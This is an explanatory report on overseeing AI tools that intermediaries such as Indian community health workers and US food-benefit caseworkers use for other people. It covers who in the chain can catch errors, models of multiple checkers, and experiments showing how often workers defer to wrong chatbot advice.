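# Overseeing AI systems that one person operates on behalf of another

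## How AI reaches people through someone else

In intermediated use of artificial intelligence (AI), one person operates an AI system on behalf of another. The operator, or intermediary, may be a village health worker, a caseworker in a benefits office, a clerk, or a shopkeeper who pays out cash for a bank. The affected person is the patient, client, customer or farmer whom the AI's output concerns. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash both reads the answer and lives with the result. In intermediated use, the operator reads the answer, but the affected person lives with the result. For example, if a health worker passes on a wrong dose, the patient who takes it may never have seen the screen.

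### Why people use technology through others

Many people have no device of their own. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 2 billion people are still offline in 2026. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Mobile networks of at least 3G standard reach 97 per cent of the world's population, including most people who are offline, so lack of coverage explains little of this. Cost is a large part of the reason. In the least developed countries the typical price of a mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average national income per head, three times the usual target for affordability. In low-income countries only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind. The cheapest phone that can go online costs a woman in a low- or middle-income country 24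 per cent of her monthly income and a man 12 per cent, according to GSMA's *Progress closing the mobile internet gender gap stalls in LMICs* (2025), a summary of the mobile industry association's yearly report.

A cheaper phone would not be enough for everyone. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) lists literacy and digital skills, along with handset prices, as the barriers people report most. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that about 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women.

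Language has a similar effect, including in rich countries. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) draws on interviews with patient navigators, who help people with limited English get medical care. Some navigators sent voice messages because their clients could not read text. One navigator taught a computer class in which a student hardly dared touch the computer because she was afraid of breaking it. Navigators who worked with teenagers and young adults saw these problems much less often.

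Sometimes the rules require people to go through an official, however well educated they are. For example, people can't enrol their own fingerprints in a state register from home. Caribou's Identities Project found that people in India almost always reach identity systems through somebody else. This may be a formal agent for Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, or an informal fixer who obtains tax numbers for a fee.

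Some services reach poor users directly. In Kenya, patients of public clinics in 24 counties text their questions about pregnancy to PROMPTS, a service that uses AI to interpret the questions and pick out the urgent ones. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that it receives about 15,000 questions a day. The patient sees the reply herself, but she needs a phone and the ability to read. If a neighbour reads the message to her, the neighbour becomes an intermediary.

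### Early research on intermediated use

Computer scientists were writing about people who use technology through someone else long before chatbots. Parikh and Ghosh (2006), in *Understanding and designing for intermediated information tasks in India*, objected that designers thought only of the primary user, the person at the keyboard. A secondary user has little or no physical access to the device and relies on a primary user as a proxy. The proxy decides what to look up and what to pass on, and may hold power over the person being helped. Secondary users therefore "might never know the full scope of actions and knowledge available to them". Parikh and Ghosh wanted interfaces that would serve both users at once.

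Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010), in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*, observed daily life in two slums in Bangalore and found three forms of help:

- In *proximate enabling* the helper puts the other person's wish into the device, for instance by dialling a number, and the other person takes it from there.
- In *proximate translation* the helper interprets what the device has produced, such as a text message that has just arrived.
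- In *surrogate usage* the helper does both.

The difference matters for catching mistakes. A woman whose nephew dials a phone number for her can still hear who answers. Under surrogate usage, she depends on the helper to word both her question and the answer she receives. Most of the AI use that concerns health workers and caseworkers is surrogate usage, so a message can go wrong at either point even when the AI makes no mistake.

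Later work describes intermediaries more favorably. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (2025) reviews studies in which they did much more than operate the technology. They connected very poor people with clinics they could afford and encouraged them to engage with information they might otherwise have passed over. Some of that research uses the term "human infrastructure" for this help, which can reach further than the technical network. These findings do not really contradict Parikh and Ghosh, since a person who chooses what to pass on can either expand or limit what someone else has access to.

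Phones and web pages mostly carried words that another person had written, and a helper who could read could relay them faithfully. An AI system produces the answer or verdict itself, and the helper may read it perfectly but have no way of telling whether it is right.

### The chain of roles

The supervisor is the more senior worker whom the intermediary reports to or consults when in doubt. The operating organisation is the ministry, charity, bank or clinic chain that deploys the AI and is accountable for it. The developer is the company or research team that builds the AI.

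| Role | What it supplies | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Symptoms, family history, papers, a photograph, a fingerprint | Advice, a referral, a payment or a refusal, usually in the intermediary's words |
| Intermediary | The question, picture or measurement that goes into the AI; the retelling of what comes out | The AI's output, and whatever the affected person says about it |
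| Supervisor | Answers to doubts; corrections | The cases that the intermediary or the software passes up |
| Operating organisation | The tool, the training, the rules for its use, often the approved documents | Usage records, supervisors' reports, complaints |
| Developer | The software and its updates | Technical records, and error reports if anyone sends them |

Parties further up this chain receive less information about the affected person. The developer may have a log of every question without knowing what happened to any patient. Patients know what happened to them, but may not know that an AI was involved.

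India's village health service is one example of the chain, and much of the research comes from there. An Accredited Social Health Activist, or ASHA, is a community health worker, a local person with brief training who gives households basic care and advice. India has more than 1.04 million ASHAs, according to the government count in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026). Each looks after roughly a thousand people, according to *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024). The government classes ASHAs as volunteers and pays them by the task. Under the selection rules in *The impact of India's accredited social health activist (ASHA) program*, an ASHA should be a woman between 21 and 45 with eight years of school, preferably one who has married into the village and will stay. States may accept less schooling where necessary.

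ASHA training is short by any count. *Training of ASHA Workers* (2015), a health minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, sets out eight days of induction and twenty days of practical skills within 18 months of joining, with up to 15 days of further training later. Other sources give 23 days, or three to four weeks. The Assam National Health Mission's *Operational Guidelines for Community Processes 2024-26* still required the eight-day induction. The national mission's *Induction Training Module for New ASHAs* covers tuberculosis, leprosy, malaria, newborn care, contraception and safe abortion, among many other topics.

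An ASHA's supervisor is an Auxiliary Nurse-Midwife (ANM), a formal employee with 18 months of training. One ANM oversees ASHAs in several villages, so an ASHA with a question cannot always reach her. Ramjee and colleagues note that an ANM does not always have the answer either.

### Three uses of AI through an intermediary

The intermediary may ask the AI for advice. For example, a mother might ask a health worker whether her three-week-old baby can drink water in the hot season. The health worker dictates the question to a chatbot on her phone, listens to the reply, and tells the mother to give breast milk only. The mother hears one sentence, spoken by the health worker. The health worker does not have to accept the chatbot's reply and can soften it, ignore it, or rephrase the question.

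In other cases the intermediary takes a picture, recording or measurement, and the AI classifies it. Suppose a health worker holds her phone near a man while he coughs. The app displays "low risk of tuberculosis", and she does not send him for a test. The accuracy of that result depends heavily on how she made the recording, including whether she stood too far away or a motorbike passed. She is also less able to check the output than in the example of the baby and the water, because she cannot hear tuberculosis in a cough herself. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) describes tools of this general type already in use among India's overstretched health workers, for tuberculosis screening and newborn monitoring.

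At a counter, the AI itself may accept or refuse a transaction or claim. For example, a widow comes to a bank agent for her pension. The agent places her finger on a reader, but the software finds no match with the print on file and refuses the payment. The agent can wipe the glass and try again but cannot override the refusal. If the widow is entitled to the money, this is a false refusal. Unlike the man with the cough, she knows at once that something has gone wrong, but she still does not get paid. India alone has nearly half a million village workers in banking, insurance and related fields, according to the same government count that IANS reported. There is much less research on AI at their counters than on health and benefits advice.

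### Language models and approved documents

Most of the new advice tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text how words follow one another and that answers questions in ordinary language. An LLM can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so it can make confident errors, which are wrong outputs that come without any sign of doubt.

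Developers often try to reduce such errors through retrieval. The software first searches a set of approved documents for relevant passages, then instructs the LLM to answer from those passages rather than from its training. ASHABot, which Microsoft Research and the Indian charity Khushi Baby built for ASHAs in Rajasthan, works this way. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi on WhatsApp. The software transcribes any speech, translates the question into English, and searches a collection that doctors have curated. GPT-4, then among the strongest LLMs, writes an answer from the search results, and the ASHA receives it in Hindi. If the collection doesn't contain an answer, the bot replies that it does not know.

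A retrieval system is limited by its documents. ASHABot's first collection was the ASHAs' seven-part training manual. When Khushi Baby tested it with 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, the bot could not answer 76, and the team had to add more material. In a later pilot, test users, including Khushi Baby's field workers, asked the bot 374 questions. They marked 273 answers as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as wrong. To the other 75 questions, the bot replied that it didn't know. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, for example over doses. Most of the "I don't know" replies came from faulty transcription or translation. For example, the software sometimes translated "asha" as "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi. Nine errors in 374 questions is a low rate, but the people who asked the questions also marked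 the answers, so the count includes only the errors they could recognise.

### Reliance and escalation

People can overrely on a fallible AI adviser, following its output when it is wrong, or underrely on it, rejecting its output when it is right, as when a health worker dismisses a correct warning because the baby looks well to her. A remedy for one can easily produce the other, so it helps to measure both together. Calibrated trust is the share of correct advice a person follows minus the share of incorrect advice they follow. A caseworker who follows 90 per cent of the good advice and 60 per cent of the bad scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as someone who never follows it.

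Early research suggested that ASHAs might rely too much on AI. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reviews work from before LLMs in which ASHAs knew little about AI, welcomed it, and often assumed its output was infallible. Simple pictures meant to explain the AI's predictions did not help much because many ASHAs misread them.

Escalation is the passing of a doubtful case to someone with more knowledge or authority. An ASHA escalates when she phones her ANM. ASHABot escalates when it cannot answer a question, by sending it to several ANMs and returning the most common answer to the ASHA. Escalation therefore begins when the worker has a doubt or the software identifies a question it cannot answer. In ordinary use, ASHABot would have forwarded the 75 questions it could not answer but none of the nine it got wrong. When one person operates an AI for another, safety depends on who in the chain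 can notice an error and how that error reaches someone who can correct it.

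## What each person in the chain can and cannot notice

### Four conditions for catching an error

To catch an error in an AI's output, a person must see the output, know enough to judge it, have the time and a reason to object, and be able to reach someone who can correct it. A patient may know that penicillin gives her a rash, but she cannot object if the health worker never tells her that the app has recommended it. A health worker may doubt a dose but pass it on anyway because her supervisor is not answering the phone.

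*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system. The first is *causal power*, an action that can avert the harm, which an overseer with a broken stop button may lack. The others are *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action; *self-control*, which includes the ability to stay focused on a dull task; and *fitting intentions*, a wish to prevent the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks epistemic access down further. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

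When one person operates an AI system for another, different people usually meet different requirements for overseeing it. The patient cares most about the outcome and knows her own household, while the supervisor knows more medicine. Neither can do much alone, so oversight depends a good deal on what people in the chain tell each other.

Overseers also need more than formal authority to override a system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a profiling system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override the system, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their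 superiors.

### Five errors and who can notice them

The table applies the four conditions to five common errors. Its entries are inferences from what each party usually sees and knows, not measurements.

| Error | Affected person | Intermediary | Supervisor | Operating organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech ("three days" becomes "three weeks") | Hears only the advice, but may find it odd | Can catch it by reading the transcript, if the app displays one | Unlikely to notice without the recording | Can compare recordings with transcripts afterwards |
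| Wrong facts about the person (age 56 instead of 65) | Knows the truth, but must hear what the intermediary entered | Can catch it by reading the facts back | Unlikely to notice without meeting the person | Can catch only impossible or conflicting entries |
| Wrong rule or medical fact (an outdated dose) | Rarely knows | Knows only what her training covered | Well placed, if she looks at the case | Can check the documents and correct them for everyone |
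| Advice wrong for this household ("boil the water", where there is no fuel) | Knows at once | Often knows, if she lives nearby | Rarely knows | Almost never knows |
| False refusal (a widow's fingerprint does not match) | Knows that she has not received her money | Sees the refusal, but may not know whether it is false | Knows only if someone reports it | Can count refusals, but cannot tell which are false |

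People at the top of the chain tend to know the most about the rules, while those at the bottom know the most about the household. The affected person's knowledge can easily go unused, because she cannot correct something she has not heard. If the health worker reads out "you are 56 and take no other medicines", a patient who has never been to school can point out a mistake, but she cannot do so if she hears only "take one tablet twice a day".

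A wrong rule, such as an outdated dose in the approved documents, also does more damage than a misheard word in one consultation, because it can spoil every consultation that draws on it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers study many outputs together and change the system. They add compliance oversight to enforce legal and contractual duties.

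Some faults are visible only when someone looks at many cases together. Suppose a fingerprint reader fails four times as often for people who do heavy manual work. A bank agent who sees one failure a week will probably blame a dirty finger. The bank could find the pattern if it records its customers' occupations and someone thinks to compare failure rates across them.

### Errors that show at once, later or never

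People can notice immediately when a chatbot wrongly refuses a request or gives an irrelevant reply. Other errors take longer to notice. A wrong dose may become apparent after two days, when a child gets worse, and a miscalculated benefit may become apparent after a year, when the benefits office demands the money back. By then the family may not connect the harm with the advice.

Some errors may never be noticed. If an app wrongly rates a recording of a man's cough as low risk, he may die of tuberculosis months later without anyone remembering the recording. A woman whose caseworker wrongly tells her she does not qualify for a benefit has no reason to think about it again.

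*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts a case in which patients noticed a fault before the operators could. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain series of wrong commands, a software fault caused the machine to deliver radiation while the display indicated that it had not, so technicians gave the dose again. They could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose.

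A patient with an undiagnosed illness gets no warning of the mistake at the time, so complaints give a distorted picture of an AI's errors. A charity that receives fifty calls about refused payments and none about missed tuberculosis cannot tell from those calls which mistake is more common. Hidden errors also make the AI look more reliable than it is. A health worker who never hears that any of its advice was wrong may reasonably conclude that it is always right, and check it less.

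### A simple model of several checkers

A short calculation gives an idea of what several imperfect checkers can achieve. If they miss errors independently of one another, then:

share of cases that go wrong = AI's error rate × intermediary's miss rate × supervisor's miss rate × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the intermediary misses 60 per cent of the errors. The supervisor reviews a random 5 per cent of cases and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them. She therefore catches 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent of the errors that the intermediary missed, and misses the other 96 per cent. The share of cases that go wrong is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.96 = 5.76 per cent. If an affected person catches 20 per cent of the errors that the others miss, the share falls to 0.0576 × 0.80, or about 4.6 per cent.

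In this example the supervisor is four times as good at spotting errors as the patient, but she prevents far fewer because she sees so few cases. She would have to review a quarter of all cases to prevent as many. If she reviews only the cases that the intermediary flags as doubtful, she sees none of the errors that the intermediary missed. Without the patient's help, 6 per cent of cases would then go wrong, the same as with no supervisor.

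The model assumes that noticing an error is enough to fix it, but *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the US food-benefit programme, treats noticing and fixing as separate steps. In the simulation, the AI flags 80 per cent of detectable payment errors and human reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors among the flags, so together they fix 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 per cent of detectable errors. When reviewers saw only cases the AI had flagged, lowering either figure to 60 per cent left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors the AI did not flag, raised that number to 24 or 25.

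Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the intermediary in the invented example wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers. Correct answers make up 90 per cent of cases, so she turns a right answer into a wrong one in 4.5 per cent of all cases, more than the 4 per cent she corrects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as a signal-detection task. In such tasks, a person who raises the alarm more readily catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms.

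### Why the simple model is too hopeful

Multiplying the miss rates makes sense only if one checker's misses have nothing to do with another's. People who lack the same knowledge will tend to miss the same errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a correction for this in a study of specialists who look for breast cancer on X-rays with a computer's help:

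chance that both miss = (one's miss rate × the other's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two people find the same cases difficult. If it is positive, the share of errors they both miss is higher than the product of their individual miss rates. If it is negative, each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose 1,000 cases from the invented example contain 100 errors. Half are easy to spot, such as an answer to the wrong question, and half are hard, such as an outdated dose that neither the health worker nor the patient could recognise. The health worker catches 80 per cent of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, which is still 40 per cent overall. The patient catches 40 per cent of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, which is still 20 per cent overall. Together they miss 6 easy errors and all 50 hard ones, for a total of 56. Multiplying their overall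 miss rates of 60 and 80 per cent would have given 48.

The supervisor still reviews 5 per cent of cases at random. If she catches every easy error and 60 per cent of the hard ones in these cases, she still catches 80 per cent of the errors in them overall. About 54 of the 1,000 cases now go wrong, instead of 46, and nearly nine in ten of these involve hard errors. If the supervisor learned the outdated dose from the same manual, she will miss those errors too. Some of ASHABot's wrong answers came from its approved documents in this way.

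Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work. In 1984 they ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance, and on some tests eight failed.

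A supervisor who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may find that both make the same mistake. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at recognising synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. On this task, a person provided a more independent check than a second model would have, though not necessarily an accurate one.

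The affected person may be useful for the same reason. Suppose the health worker catches 40 of every 100 errors and the affected person catches another 20, all about her own household. Together they catch 60, whereas independent checkers with the same catch rates would catch 52.

Catch rates can also fall when people think checking is unnecessary or someone else's job. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much checking is worth a worker's time. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the time lost later if the error gets through, and R is the time it takes to repair an error. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and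 10 to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it gets through, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85 per cent.

Lijo's worker counts all 600 minutes, whoever loses them. In intermediated use, the affected person bears most of the loss. If the health worker herself would lose 60 minutes and counted only those, the threshold would be 5 / 50, or 10 per cent, and she would have no reason to check the AI in the invented example. Many health workers care about their patients and will count more than their own time, but an organisation that expects this is relying on goodwill.

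Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust, using AI reviewers instead of people. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true level, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. Experiments that measure how often health workers and caseworkers catch errors are better evidence about people.

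### Filter or moral crumple zone

People disagree about whether an intermediary makes an AI system safer. Those who think so argue that a trained intermediary knows things the AI does not. A village health worker may know that a family has no refrigerator for insulin, or that a woman will not mention a symptom in front of her mother-in-law. She can see that a baby is limp, even if the question typed into the chatbot was only about a fever. She can ask the chatbot again, phone someone, or decide not to pass on a bad answer. Without her, a patient who cannot read would have to use the AI alone or go without advice.

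*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child welfare call workers who saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong because of a calculation error. The workers were more likely to go against a score when it was badly wrong, and they seem to have drawn on other information from the call or from administrative records. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. For scores that were too high, a clear correction appeared only in the highest risk group.

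*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. For example, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States disagreed with their algorithm, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduced overreliance without eliminating it.

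Green adds that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it performs better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. This is a particular problem for community health workers. An ASHA asks a chatbot about a drug because she does not know the answer, so she is poorly placed to judge the reply.

On this view, the intermediary can also make errors more persuasive. A mother who might doubt advice from a phone may trust it when she hears it from a neighbour who helped her through her last pregnancy, and she may not know that it came from software. Green similarly argues that institutions can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

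If something then goes wrong, the person nearest to the output may take the blame, even if she had little control over the system. Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone* because she can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They shut off pumps they should have left running. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A health worker is in a similar position when she sees a fluent answer and no sign that the software misheard her question.

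Official rules can encourage people to blame the operator. Elish notes that under US certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Similarly, a notice telling health workers to verify every answer the AI gives could let the developer treat any wrong answer that reaches a patient as the health worker's failure to verify it.

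After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer rather than the operators, but that took months. A single harm in a village is unlikely to get that much attention, so the health worker's neighbours may not think to blame anyone but her.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. The child-welfare workers had information that did not come from the algorithm. Health workers often have such information about a household, so they can be expected to notice wrong personal details or unsuitable advice, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong dose or a misclassified cough. Independent information does not guarantee good judgement, since the judges in Green's examples had plenty of it. An intermediary can also be useful for catching errors and still be unfairly blamed for the ones she misses. In the invented example, she catches 40 errors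 out of 100 and passes on the other 60.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the decision in writing and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. In the chain of roles, this would make the operating organisation responsible for proving that its intermediaries can catch errors, which goes further than a legal duty to have a human overseer.

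### Serving an employer and a client

Intermediaries also have to satisfy two sets of people. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described this problem in public services. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers decide how general rules apply to particular people, and in effect make policy by doing so. Lipsky saw a contradiction in their work, because their employers expect them to respond to each person as an individual but they also have to process large numbers of people.

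An AI tool can worsen this conflict. The operating organisation may want the intermediary to use the tool and get through more cases, while the client needs her to stop when an answer looks wrong. An ASHA is paid by the task, so she may get nothing extra for spending twenty minutes on a doubtful reply.

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their employer's internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

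Loyalty to an employer can have this effect even without a target. The EDPS also describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one without that aim, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

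Sympathy for the client can also cause mistakes. A clerk who knows that a family is hungry may re-enter its income until the software approves the claim, even if the original refusal was correct. The family could then face a demand to repay the money.

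## Experiments on whether intermediaries recognise wrong answers

The health worker who catches 40 errors in every 100 is an invented example. To measure real catch rates, researchers show workers advice that experts have already marked as right or wrong, and record what the workers do with it. They can't measure catch rates in ordinary use because nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. Two experiments published in 2026 used this method, one with benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles and one with ASHAs in Rajasthan. Wrong advice misled many workers in both experiments, but the researchers drew different conclusions.

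### Food-benefit caseworkers in Los Angeles

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. These caseworkers advise clients but do not decide claims. A client might ask whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income, then fill in the form according to the caseworker's answer. The caseworkers also advise on a dozen or more other programmes, so they are unlikely to be experts in each.

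The researchers wanted realistic but difficult questions, so they started from federal records of the mistakes that state agencies make in SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted multiple-choice questions about these mistakes, professional auditors revised them, and two auditors confirmed each answer. Every question came with a card listing five facts about the client, such as age and disability status. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An elderly client on social security can, but a younger client without a disability cannot.

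Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 of these questions without using Google or other tools. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance instead of running a live chatbot. They collected answers from LLMs and picked the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. They set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53 to 100 per cent, by showing each caseworker in this group between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions. The results therefore apply to any chatbot of a given accuracy, including chatbots much more accurate than those of 2025.

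The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would have given 20 to 25 per cent. The average accuracy of the suggestions in the table is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
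| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy on average, and the most accurate raised it by 27 percentage points. But all three groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, and the shortfall grew from 6 points with the least accurate chatbots to 22 with the most accurate. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot reached about 80 per cent, then began to level off, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". The plateau was most pronounced on the harder questions, where caseworkers got only 65 per cent right even when every suggestion was correct.

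The caseworkers seem to have had little idea how good their chatbot was. After the test, they estimated what share of its suggestions had been correct, and the correlation between their estimates and the true share was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A charity that asked them whether its chatbot was reliable would have learned almost nothing from their answers. They said they had used about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and they agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to the scores.

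The researchers then looked at individual questions, using the 35 for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right without help, 72.9 per cent with a correct suggestion and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. The last figure is about half the rate at which the invented health worker overcame wrong suggestions, and it may include some lucky guesses.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Caseworkers answered three-quarters of these correctly without help, but only 29.7 per cent after a wrong suggestion. Many must have known enough to object but deferred to the chatbot anyway. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that they were not confident enough in their own knowledge to overrule it.

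Four questions in each test had answers that depended on the client's circumstances. Unaided caseworkers got 33.1 per cent of these right, and those who saw a wrong suggestion got 6.9 per cent right. These figures are rough because each caseworker saw at most two such questions with a wrong suggestion. Even so, they suggest that knowing the client may not be enough for an intermediary to catch errors. The caseworkers could see the client's age and disability status on screen, but to correct the chatbot they also had to know the rule that made those facts matter.

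### How accurate a chatbot has to be

These results make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be to do no net harm. Let U be the share of questions that caseworkers answer correctly without help, C the share with a correct suggestion, and W the share with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability p, caseworkers will be right in this share of cases:

pC + (1 − p)W

The chatbot breaks even when this equals U, which gives

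p = (U − W) / (C − W)

For easy questions, p = (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3 / 55.7, or about 81 per cent. The last column of the table is calculated from the experiment's data and does not appear in the paper.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
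| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Caseworkers get so few of the hard questions right by themselves that a chatbot that is right only one time in five would improve their answers. On easy questions, a chatbot that is right three times in four would make their answers worse.

Suppose a chatbot is 75 per cent accurate on both easy and hard questions. If caseworkers used it, 71 or 72 out of 100 clients with easy questions would get a correct answer, down from 75 without it. Out of 100 with hard questions, 54 would, up from 22. The total gain is much larger than the loss, but clients with easy questions would have been better off with a caseworker who had no chatbot.

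The figure for easy questions is the least certain because it comes from only four questions. The contrast between easy and hard questions may also be exaggerated, because the researchers used the control group's answers both to sort the questions by difficulty and to set the unaided scores. A question that the control group answered well partly by luck would count as easy, and its unaided score would be too high. The reverse applies to hard questions. The true break-even points are probably somewhat closer together than 81 and 17 per cent.

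In the middle of the test, 37 per cent of caseworkers failed an attention check, a question that instructed them to choose an answer they would not otherwise have chosen. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Among those who passed, the same calculation gives break-even points of 86 per cent for easy questions, 55 for medium and 16 for hard, so inattention does not explain the pattern.

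The ban on outside tools probably matters more. Over 60 per cent of the caseworkers said they used Google at least once a day, and many phoned or messaged colleagues. With Google and colleagues to consult, they would presumably have got more than 49 per cent right, which would raise the break-even point, but they might also have checked the chatbot's answers, which would lower it.

A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85 per cent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On the sets of 45 questions that the caseworkers answered, it would have scored between 76 and 82 per cent. That is far above the break-even point for hard questions and close to the one for easy questions. The chatbot probably does better than its average on easy questions, since the LLMs in the study produced few plausible wrong answers to them. On these figures, it would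 do most clients more good than harm.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. But a client wrongly told that she does not qualify may go without food benefits for months, while a small error over a deduction may cost her a few dollars. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. Their data do not show whether that would help, and these may be the questions that caseworkers get wrong without one.

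### The same advice in four voices

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) asked whether the way a chatbot speaks affects how well ASHAs recognise its mistakes. In August 2024 they met individually with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, with help from Khushi Baby. The women had worked as ASHAs for about 15 years on average, and none had used an LLM chatbot.

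Each ASHA looked at pictures of WhatsApp conversations in Hindi. In every picture an ASHA had asked a question and a chatbot had replied. There were four chatbots, which gave the same information in different voices:

- A plain chatbot, with a robot as its picture, simply stated the advice.
- A majority chatbot described what most ASHAs do, for example that 84 per cent of those in the area give the tuberculosis vaccine at birth.
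- A peer-story chatbot attributed the advice to one colleague, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".
- A health-department chatbot had the department's emblem as its picture and cited its guidelines.

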